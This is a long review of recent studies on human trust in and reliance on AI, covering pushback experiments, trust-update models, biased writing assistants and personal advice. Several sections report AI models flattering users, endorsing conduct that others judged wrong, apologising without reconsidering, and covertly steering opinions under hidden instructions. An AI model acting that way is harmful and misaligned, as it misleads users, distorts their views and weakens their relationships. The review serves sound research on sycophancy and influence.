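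An LLM labelled the 32,340 replies on four aspects: whether the model kept its claim, whose authority it appealed to, how it treated the user, and what support it offered. Earlier studies had mostly recorded only whether a model held or reversed its position. The separate labels show that models often sound as if they are giving way when they are not. They kept the original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5%. Yet they validated the user in 85.1% of replies, for example by apologising or saying that she had a good point. About a third of replies contained an explicit apology, and 58.7% of those still kept the claim. Models also apologised more when the challenge was more forceful, although the more forceful challenges gave no better reasons.

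Keeping the claim was often correct. Alnasser and colleagues checked the first answers to the purely factual questions and found that about 96% were right. But how much a user can infer from a reversal depends on the model. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%, so a user who gets the small model to back down learns very little about whether its answer was wrong.

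Models also seldom pointed users to an outside expert or source, except when giving certain kinds of advice. After a challenge, they did so in 57.3% of replies about health advice and 49.4% about legal advice, but in only 5.7% of replies to factual questions and 3.0% to requests for explanation. They did this much less often in politics and religion than in health and law, perhaps because no single profession is the obvious one to consult.

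The scripted challenges were bare assertions such as "That's baseless", but a real user might give a good reason to change the answer. Alnasser and colleagues worry that people will mistake an apology for a correction and accept an answer that the model never reconsidered. This is plausible, but the study could not test it because no human users took part.

### Preferring humans but following the machine

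Surveys that ask people whom they believe tend to find that they favour humans. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults identical health advice attributed to a licensed nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. People rated the advice as more credible when they thought it came from the human nurse. Whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. For instance, participants found advice to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux less credible than advice to seek emergency care, although both were accurate in the circumstances described. People may therefore accept what a chatbot says partly because it already seems right to them.

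These were ratings of advice to a fictional patient, and how people rate such advice can differ from how they use advice given to them. Psychologists call the preference for human advisers "algorithm aversion". *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* notes that it is unclear whether this preference affects how much people use the advice they get.

AI advice had more influence than human advice in a German study. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.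 The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

Stated trust still helps predict which people will accept what an AI says. In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers. The health ratings and fund choices suggest that stated trust is a worse predictor of whether people in general will follow a machine less than a human, but those results come from separate studies of different kinds of advice.

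### Do puzzles say anything about ordinary use?

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they tested one type of reasoning in a single session, and few people ask chatbots puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. The puzzles are also unusual in a way that favours their result, because each has a wrong answer that most people find tempting, and the assistant gave that answer. A chatbot's mistake about a tax rule or a train time may not be as tempting. On the other hand, anyone can check the answer to a puzzle by working through it, while a user who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may have to consult another source to detect an error.

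The studies of factual questions and investments show that people also follow wrong answers outside puzzles. The investment study is more convincing because it had a large sample (3,700 people, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026)) and compared the chatbot with human advisers. Good advice in the investment study helped about as much as a correct assistant did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Bad advice did about twice as much harm as a wrong assistant did in that experiment (almost 30 points, compared with 14).

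None of these experiments shows how often ordinary users come to believe something false, because the researchers chose how often the chatbot would be wrong. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, while the answers to factual questions in Alnasser and colleagues' study were wrong about 4% of the time. At the lower rate, people who accepted every answer would seldom go wrong on such questions, and checking each one would often waste their time. They would also get little practice at noticing errors.

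The stakes in the experiments were also low. Yazan and colleagues paid 10 pence per question, and people might take more care with their own savings. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 86% understood the need to check an AI's sources, but 38% would be happy to make an investment decision based solely on what it told them. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents held both views.

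## How does trust in an AI change with repeated use?

Someone who has used a chatbot for a year has seen it get many things right and some things wrong. If she kept a fair count of both, her trust would come to reflect how accurate it is. Whether that happens depends on which errors she notices and whether they change how much she relies on it.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple formal model of this count. They represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. Each success she observes adds a fixed amount to the first parameter, and each failure adds a fixed amount to the second. Guo and Yang fit the starting values to each person, while Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, start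 both at 1. The mean of the distribution, which is the model's prediction of her trust, is then

trust = (1 + ws·ns) / (2 + ws·ns + wf·nf)

where ns and nf are the numbers of successes and failures she has observed, and ws and wf are the weights she gives them. Before any experience, trust is 0.5.

Suppose a failure counts twice as much as a success (ws = 1, wf = 2). After 20 successes, trust is 21/22, or 0.955. One failure lowers it to 21/24, or 0.875, and full recovery takes 42 more successes. After 100 successes, one failure lowers trust only from 0.990 to 0.971, though full recovery takes 202 more successes.

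If a system is right with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at r·ws / (r·ws + (1 − r)·wf), where ws and wf are the weights a person gives to successes and failures. For a system that is right 80% of the time, trust settles at 0.8 if the weights are equal and 0.67 if failures count double. So a person who gives failures more weight than successes, and sees every failure, ends up trusting the system less than its accuracy warrants.

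Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each person steered four drones while looking for threats in their images, with help from alerts that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was lower than that of earlier models. Most people gave failures more weight than successes, but Guo and Yang distinguished three types of user with different patterns of trust, whom they called Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

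### Errors that nobody notices

The model assumes that the user finds out whether the system was right, but chatbot users often don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user catches a quarter of its errors. Out of every 100 answers, she catches 5 of the 20 errors and counts the other 95 answers as successes. If she weights successes and failures equally, her trust approaches 95%. Giving failures double weight lowers this only to about 90%, and she would have to give a failure nearly five times the weight of a success to end up at 80%.

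Her mistake is to count unchecked answers as successes. If she caught those 5 errors by checking 25 answers at random, and counted only those 25, she would have 20 successes and 5 failures, which gives the correct 80%. This correction fails if she catches only the obvious errors, because then even the answers she checks seem more accurate than they are.

Users can't always check whether an AI's answer was good. A user can test a spreadsheet formula, but she may never learn whether she was right to forgive her sister. Suppose she has seen 50 formulas work. If she keeps one count for the chatbot as a whole, her trust is 51/52, or 0.98, when she asks about her sister. If she keeps a separate count for family advice, her trust in that advice is still 0.5. Success with formulas is some evidence of general competence, so the sensible figure probably lies in between. But a single count is easier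 to keep, since the same product answers both questions in the same confident tone, and she may never see the family advice fail, which would lower the count.

### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first three experiments, students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were so hard that students got only about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an LLM that had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the LLM argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the last question, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often students switched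 to its answer.

The first two experiments had 123 and 128 students, and the last question was one the student felt unsure about. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. In this experiment, 203 students talked to the LLM, and another 217 saw only a one-line hint. The table gives the share of students who switched after a conversation. "Feedback" means students learned the correct answer after each question.

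| Last question | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that about 40% of such unsure students would have switched anyway, so the assistant's influence probably explains only part of the 61%. Feedback also had a drawback when the assistant's record was good. In the first experiment, after an assistant had given four right answers, students switched to its wrong answer in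 96% of cases, although this figure comes from only 24 students.

The design made it unusually hard to spot a bad assistant without feedback. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with her twice and disagreed twice, so she could not tell them apart by comparing their answers with her own. Outside the experiment, someone who knows a subject well would get a useful warning when a chatbot keeps contradicting her, so the result probably applies best to subjects that people know little about, which are also the ones they are most likely to ask for help with.

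Students in the third experiment who got no feedback still sided with the assistant in 81% of early disagreements when it argued for a true answer, compared with 48% when it argued for a false one. Yet those who had heard only false arguments relied on the assistant just as much at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

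A fourth experiment, in which 263 people recruited online received feedback, compared an LLM with human advisers. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people switched answers 83% of the time for the LLM and 50% for a human. After the adviser had given four right answers, the rates were 90% and 51%. After two right and two wrong, they were 55% and 45%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in LLMs and lose it rather than gain it. A good record may still help somewhat, since the switching rate for the LLM rose from 74% to 90% in a post hoc comparison that matched how often it argued for the truth.

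Nobody in these experiments earned money for accuracy, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for a year of use.

### Beliefs that barely move

People often report no change in what they expect from an AI, even after feedback on its answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed data from an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026). The 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants saw the assistant's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right in future.

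Of the 7,200 ratings, 67.3% were the same as the one before. Biswas and colleagues compared the changes with a benchmark that is in effect the Beta model with equal weights, starting from each person's own opening belief. Overall, ratings moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.494), but the ratings that changed moved nearly as far (a slope of 0.949). People who look like slow learners on average may therefore be making occasional changes of about the right size. The second slope doesn't prove that they learn well, however, because excluding unchanged ratings was bound to raise it.

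A person's belief may also change even when her rating doesn't. Suppose she starts at 70%, and her opening belief has the weight of ten observations, a value the researchers often used. In the benchmark, a failure in the first round lowers her belief to 64%. After six successes and three failures, one more success raises it only from 68.4% to 70.0%, and she may not bother to move a slider for that. Consistent with this explanation, people changed their ratings more often when a result surprised them, and slightly more often in the first three rounds of a task than later.

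But small unreported changes should eventually add up to one worth reporting, and some people never changed their rating within a task across all 30 rounds. By the end of a task, their ratings were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. The results they saw had differed from their expectations just as much as other people's had, so at least some of them seem not to have learned from the feedback.

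Without feedback, people may learn nothing about their adviser even over a much longer series. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way an AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw whether an AI rated "over" or "under" as more likely, and could then revise their estimate. They apparently did not find out the true ages during the task. The AI's influence on their estimates did not change noticeably over the 160 rounds.

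The AI was right 76% of the time, while people's first estimates favoured the correct side 62% of the time and their revised estimates 66%. They would have been right more often if they had always adopted the AI's verdict, so in this experiment the lack of learning left them relying on it too little. The researchers told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, but this barely affected how much they revised their estimates. Afterwards, the participants who had been told estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, and the others estimated 67%.

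Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Those who put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less moved from an average of 2.5% to 32% when the AI disagreed. Those who started between 40% and 50% moved up by only about 8 points. Taken at face value, the AI's error rates imply the opposite pattern. It labelled 83% of people over 21 as "over", along with 30% of those who were not, so an "over" verdict should multiply the odds of being over 21 by about 2.8. That would move someone from 2.5% to only 7%, but from 45% to 69%. Large retreats from near-certainty may still have been sensible, given how often participants' own judgements were wrong. How far someone follows an AI therefore depends heavily on her prior belief, as well as on how much she trusts the AI in general.

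Trust in an AI fell only slowly when it gave misleading explanations in *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of 205 people. Participants rated their trust in a series of AI answers from 1 to 7, and most of the answers were wrong but came with a persuasive explanation. Average trust fell from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. Trust in each answer depended on its own explanation. It was 0.37 points higher when the answer was correct, while whether the previous answer had been misleading changed it by only 0.01 points.

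Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell to about 2 after ten detected errors in a row and rose above 5.8 after ten good answers. The drop is weak evidence of learning, because they counted an error as detected whenever a person gave it a trust rating of 3 or lower. Someone who rates everything low would produce long runs of "detected" errors followed by another low rating. Most people gave the same answer about their trust in AI in general before and after the study. About 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved from "neutral" to "somewhat trust".

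### When it pays to stop checking

People also choose how often to check, and an AI's developer may respond to that choice. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study this with an evolutionary game, a model in which strategies that earn more spread because others copy them. They define trust as checking less often. One population consists of users and the other of creators, who supply either safe or unsafe AI. A user meets the same creator for several rounds and follows one of five strategies:

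- Always use the AI and never check it.
- Never use it.
- Check every round, and use the AI only if it was safe the last time.
- Do the same until the AI has been safe several times in a row, then use it freely and check only now and then.
- Do the same until the AI has been unsafe several times in a row, then stop using it and check only now and then.

In the main example, a safe AI is worth 4 per round to a user and an unsafe one costs her 0.8. A creator earns 4 whenever someone uses the AI, but pays 0.5 to make it safe or a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. There are ten rounds, users relax after three results of the same kind, and they then check a quarter of the time. If each check costs 0.5, the formulas in the paper give these average payoffs per round:

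| User's strategy | User, safe AI | User, unsafe AI | Creator, safe AI | Creator, unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

When users check the AI, creators get a much higher payoff from safe AI than from unsafe AI (3.50 against 0.39). But once all creators make safe AI, users who never check get the highest payoff, so others copy them. When hardly anyone checks, unsafe AI gives creators the higher payoff (3.90 against 3.50), so they switch to it, and users lose by using it.

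In simulations of a very large population with these values, creators stayed safe if checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When each check reduced a user's payoff by 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. When each check reduced it by 1, users stopped checking, creators became unsafe, and users then stopped using the AI. When the simulated users learned by trial and error, creators stayed safe even with larger reductions, because users still checked sometimes as they tried actions at random.

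The outcome also depends on the penalty. If it exceeds the cost of safety, a state in which everyone uses safe AI and nobody checks is stable. Full trust can therefore last in Bashir and colleagues' model, although they conclude that users must not trust AI fully. If the penalty is lower, unsafe AI can take over, and users keep using it if it is still better for them than no AI. Checking matters most in this case, but it can also help a population reach the safe state, because a state in which nobody uses AI is also stable whenever unsafe AI does net harm.

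The game assumes that a check always reveals an unsafe AI, and that each creator is either always safe or always unsafe. Real chatbots make occasional errors that a check may miss. The temptation to stop checking would let more of these errors go unnoticed. If the user of the chatbot that is right 80% of the time ends up catching only one error in ten, and still counts the other nine as successes, her trust approaches 98%.

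### What the Beta model gets right and wrong

The Beta model can explain why people lose trust in LLMs more readily than they gain it, if trust starts high. Suppose its two parameters start at 8 and 2, which gives a trust of 0.8, and successes and failures count equally. Four successes raise trust to 0.86, while four failures lower it to 0.57. The drop is larger only because a failure is further from what the person expected. This roughly matches what Jones and colleagues found with feedback. The version that starts at 0.5 does not match their finding, because four successes would then raise trust as much as four failures lower it.

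The model can also explain steady reliance without feedback, as long as people have no successes or failures to count. It does not explain as easily why the students who resisted false arguments then relied on the same assistant as much as ever. It also predicts that trust will change at least slightly after every result, whereas two-thirds of the ratings in Biswas and colleagues' data did not change, and rounding probably explains only part of that. The tiny effect of the previous answer in Fan and colleagues' study does not necessarily contradict the model, because they measured trust in single answers, while the model describes trust in the system.

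Musaffar and colleagues tested an extended version of the model, with separate weights for humans and AI, on 25 teams of three students who answered trivia questions alongside an AI. After each question, the students divided points among themselves and the AI according to how much they trusted each answer. As the model predicts, they gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its failures accumulated. But the model predicted how individual students divided their points less accurately than simply assuming an equal split.

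The weights are also fixed, so the model cannot represent a user who learns how sycophantic a chatbot is and discounts its agreement, or the trust that develops between a population and an AI that learns from it. Even a model that predicts trust correctly may not predict reliance. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students who had learned after every question that the assistant was wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its answer on the last question.

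## What do AI writing help and personal advice do to a person's views?

Many experiments on reliance use questions with a right answer, so researchers can count people's mistakes. They can't do this when someone gets help with an essay on the death penalty or advice about a quarrel with a sister, because there is no right answer to check against. Instead, researchers compare people's views after they have worked with models given different instructions, and sometimes also ask for their views beforehand.

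### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test whether an LLM writing tool can change its user's opinion on a public issue. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

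People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side in their posts as people who wrote alone. They still wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the assistant favourable to social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion about as far the other way. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small.

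The people who wrote alone saw none of the assistant's arguments, so the assistant might have influenced its users just by showing them one-sided arguments, as a leaflet would. Jakesch and colleagues also did not ask for people's opinions before they wrote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both problems in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

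*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who had used the biased assistant were almost half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. The assistant also moved people further than the fixed list did.

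In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, this time from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant began an essay on banning the death penalty with "In my view," the assistant completed the sentence by arguing that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment and so violates the US constitution. People who had the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not shift.

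Few people noticed the assistant's bias. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30% of people in the 2023 experiment thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some people before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who received no warning. This surprised Williams-Ceci, who told Dolan that similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

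### Why would a suggestion change what someone thinks?

Part of the shift could come from arguments in the suggestions that the writer had not considered, but the fixed list contained the same arguments and had less effect. Jakesch and colleagues also found that people's writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument would probably build gradually.

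People may also come to believe what they have written, and psychologists explain this in several ways. According to self-perception theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written three sentences in favour of testing concludes that they must favour it. In cognitive dissonance theory, they change their opinion because they are uncomfortable that it conflicts with what they wrote. A third explanation is biased scanning, in which writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and the writer is still thinking of them when answering the survey. If that is the whole explanation, the shift should fade as the arguments do. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

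The assistant's advantage over the fixed list fits all three, but people also read the list before they started, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. In the first experiment, about 30% of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes shifted too. They may have put the suggested ideas into their own words, or reading the suggestions may have been enough. Because these people chose not to accept anything, they are not strictly comparable with those who wrote alone. However, someone who rejects every argument for testing was probably less in favor of it to begin with, which would make any shift look smaller.

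*Reactive Writers* (2026) examines how people write with AI suggestions, based on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions. Writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. They often did this before they had worked out their own ideas, and then elaborated on the suggested ones. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

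One possible reason warnings fail is that they work by making people trust a source less, and a writer who thinks an argument is her own has no source to distrust. If that is right, co-writing can change beliefs without any deference to the assistant, and advice to "trust AI less" would not help much. Nobody has tested this explanation, and people may simply have paid little attention to the warning. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now uses AI for writing help only after writing down his own thoughts.

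In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. This helps people who struggle to put their views into words. But given the co-writing experiments, some of these writers may have adopted the AI's version of their opinion and then recognised it as their own.

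The co-writing experiments used paid online participants and a single writing session, and they did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use. The researchers also deliberately made the assistants strongly biased, and an ordinary assistant might behave quite differently. In early trials, Jakesch and colleagues found that the model's suggestions followed the writer's view when the writer argued firmly for one side. To keep the model on its assigned side, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Without such an instruction, an assistant may more often reinforce the views people already hold.

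### How often do models take the user's side?

Reinforcement of this kind is a bigger worry in personal advice, where people often want an outside view of their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and here it includes approving of the user's actions as well as agreeing with their claims.

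On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the asker's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. The Decoder described one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable". The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

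According to the paper's headline figure, models endorse users' actions 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. The models' endorsement rate on general advice would then be about 87%. However, the researchers excluded answers that neither clearly endorsed nor rejected the user's conduct. For a typical model, this left only 885 of 3,027 answers to general requests.

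The Reddit result is also weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems. The researchers selected posts where humans had found the poster at fault, so every error a model made counted as sycophancy, and a model answering at random would have scored 50%. A fairer test is to show a model the same conflict from both sides. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with GPT-5.4-mini, which cleared both parties in 25% of 1,591 pairs, the same rate that random verdicts would produce. The paper's evidence of sycophancy is clearer on opinion questions with two possible answers. The model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the question set, while a neutral model would average 50%.

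### What flattering advice does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then tested the effects of such advice in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had found the poster at fault. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of an affirming reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

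| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

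"Repair" here means apologising, trying to make things better or changing something about oneself. The same effect appeared in people's messages to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

A warm, informal tone did not change how much the replies influenced people's judgement. Believing that a reply came from a human rather than an AI did not change this either, although people rated the supposed human as more trustworthy. The studies of health and investment advice also found a difference between how much people said they trusted advice and how much it influenced them.

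These experiments can't show how much of the difference is due to flattery, because they had no neutral reply for comparison. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the affirming model in the live chat had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism that made people doubt themselves. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

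The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so it is also unclear who was in the right, and someone who left the chat less willing to apologise may not have owed an apology. The evidence of harm is stronger in the imagined conflicts, where the affirming replies moved people away from a verdict that many outsiders shared. All three experiments measured intentions, so we don't know how many people later made up with the other person.

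### Why people may prefer the worse advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggest that people value affirmation because it supports their view of themselves as decent people. They may not experience it as flattery. Participants described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often for this model as for the other. In the experiment that varied the source, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

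People also have little besides their own view of a situation to judge an adviser by. A woman who believes she treated her sister fairly will think that an adviser who agrees has understood the situation, and that one who disagrees has missed something. If the advice is bad, the harm may come months later, or fall on her sister, who doesn't rate the chatbot. The same reasons could explain why Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might distort their judgement.

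Naveed and Fain's results suggest that dislike of being challenged affects people's ratings of an AI more than a taste for extra flattery does. They had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary version had no special instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with them enough.

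In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. The raters never saw this test, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate model. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so a model that disagreed more tactfully might have lost less approval.

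### Studies that find little or no harm

Sycophancy had little visible effect on the views of Naveed and Fain's participants. People changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions, and the rate was similar for all four versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall difference among the four versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed moderate effects. Opinions on plastic bans may also be harder to change than people's views of their own quarrels. And counting changed ratings reveals little about the influence of a model that mainly confirms what people already think.

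In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. An LLM grader scored the final drafts about 0.3 points higher than the first ones on a scale from 0 to 5. On this easy task, drafts improved with every version, and final quality did not differ significantly between them. People who had the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but their emails did not score significantly higher. Nobody revised without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

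In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model was given either no information about the person, information from their earlier conversations or a profile based on a questionnaire. Over the five days, people in all three groups found the model more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became somewhat more inclined to take its advice. The personalised models did not make people feel closer to them than the model without information did, regret more of what they had shared or accept more impossible suggestions in a test at the end. Personalisation also did not affect people's general confidence in their ability to cope.

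People who had talked to the model without personal information, or to the one with a memory, were less comfortable afterwards about asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose model had a profile showed no such fall for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a questionnaire seems more machine-like and therefore less of a substitute for people. But no group spent the five days talking to a friend or writing a diary instead of using AI, so we can't tell whether the model caused the fall, or how much of people's growing appreciation was specific to AI.

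The quality of advice also affects whether people accept it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes et al. (2026) in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This protects users somewhat from poorly argued advice, but probably less from a fluent argument that they were right all along.

### A shift in values that soon faded

A model may influence people even when it neither flatters them nor takes a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After writing each piece of advice, people rated how well 19 short descriptions of a person's values fitted them, on a scale from 1 to 6. From these ratings the researchers calculated

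personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

where each term is the average rating for a group of values. Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. A score of zero means that a person gives personal and social values equal weight.

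People advised on the first and third dilemmas without AI. Before advising on the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. All groups initially leaned slightly towards social focus. Relative to the summary readers' scores, scores moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points after talking to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). This was mainly because people who talked to the AI rated self-enhancement higher, while their ratings of concern for others changed little.

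By the end of the next task, which took about six minutes, the difference from the readers had almost disappeared. This is a reason for caution about the other experiments, since Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured people's views immediately after the advice. But the comparison is not exact, because Rahman and colleagues changed the subject before measuring again, and someone who keeps thinking about the same quarrel may keep her new view longer.

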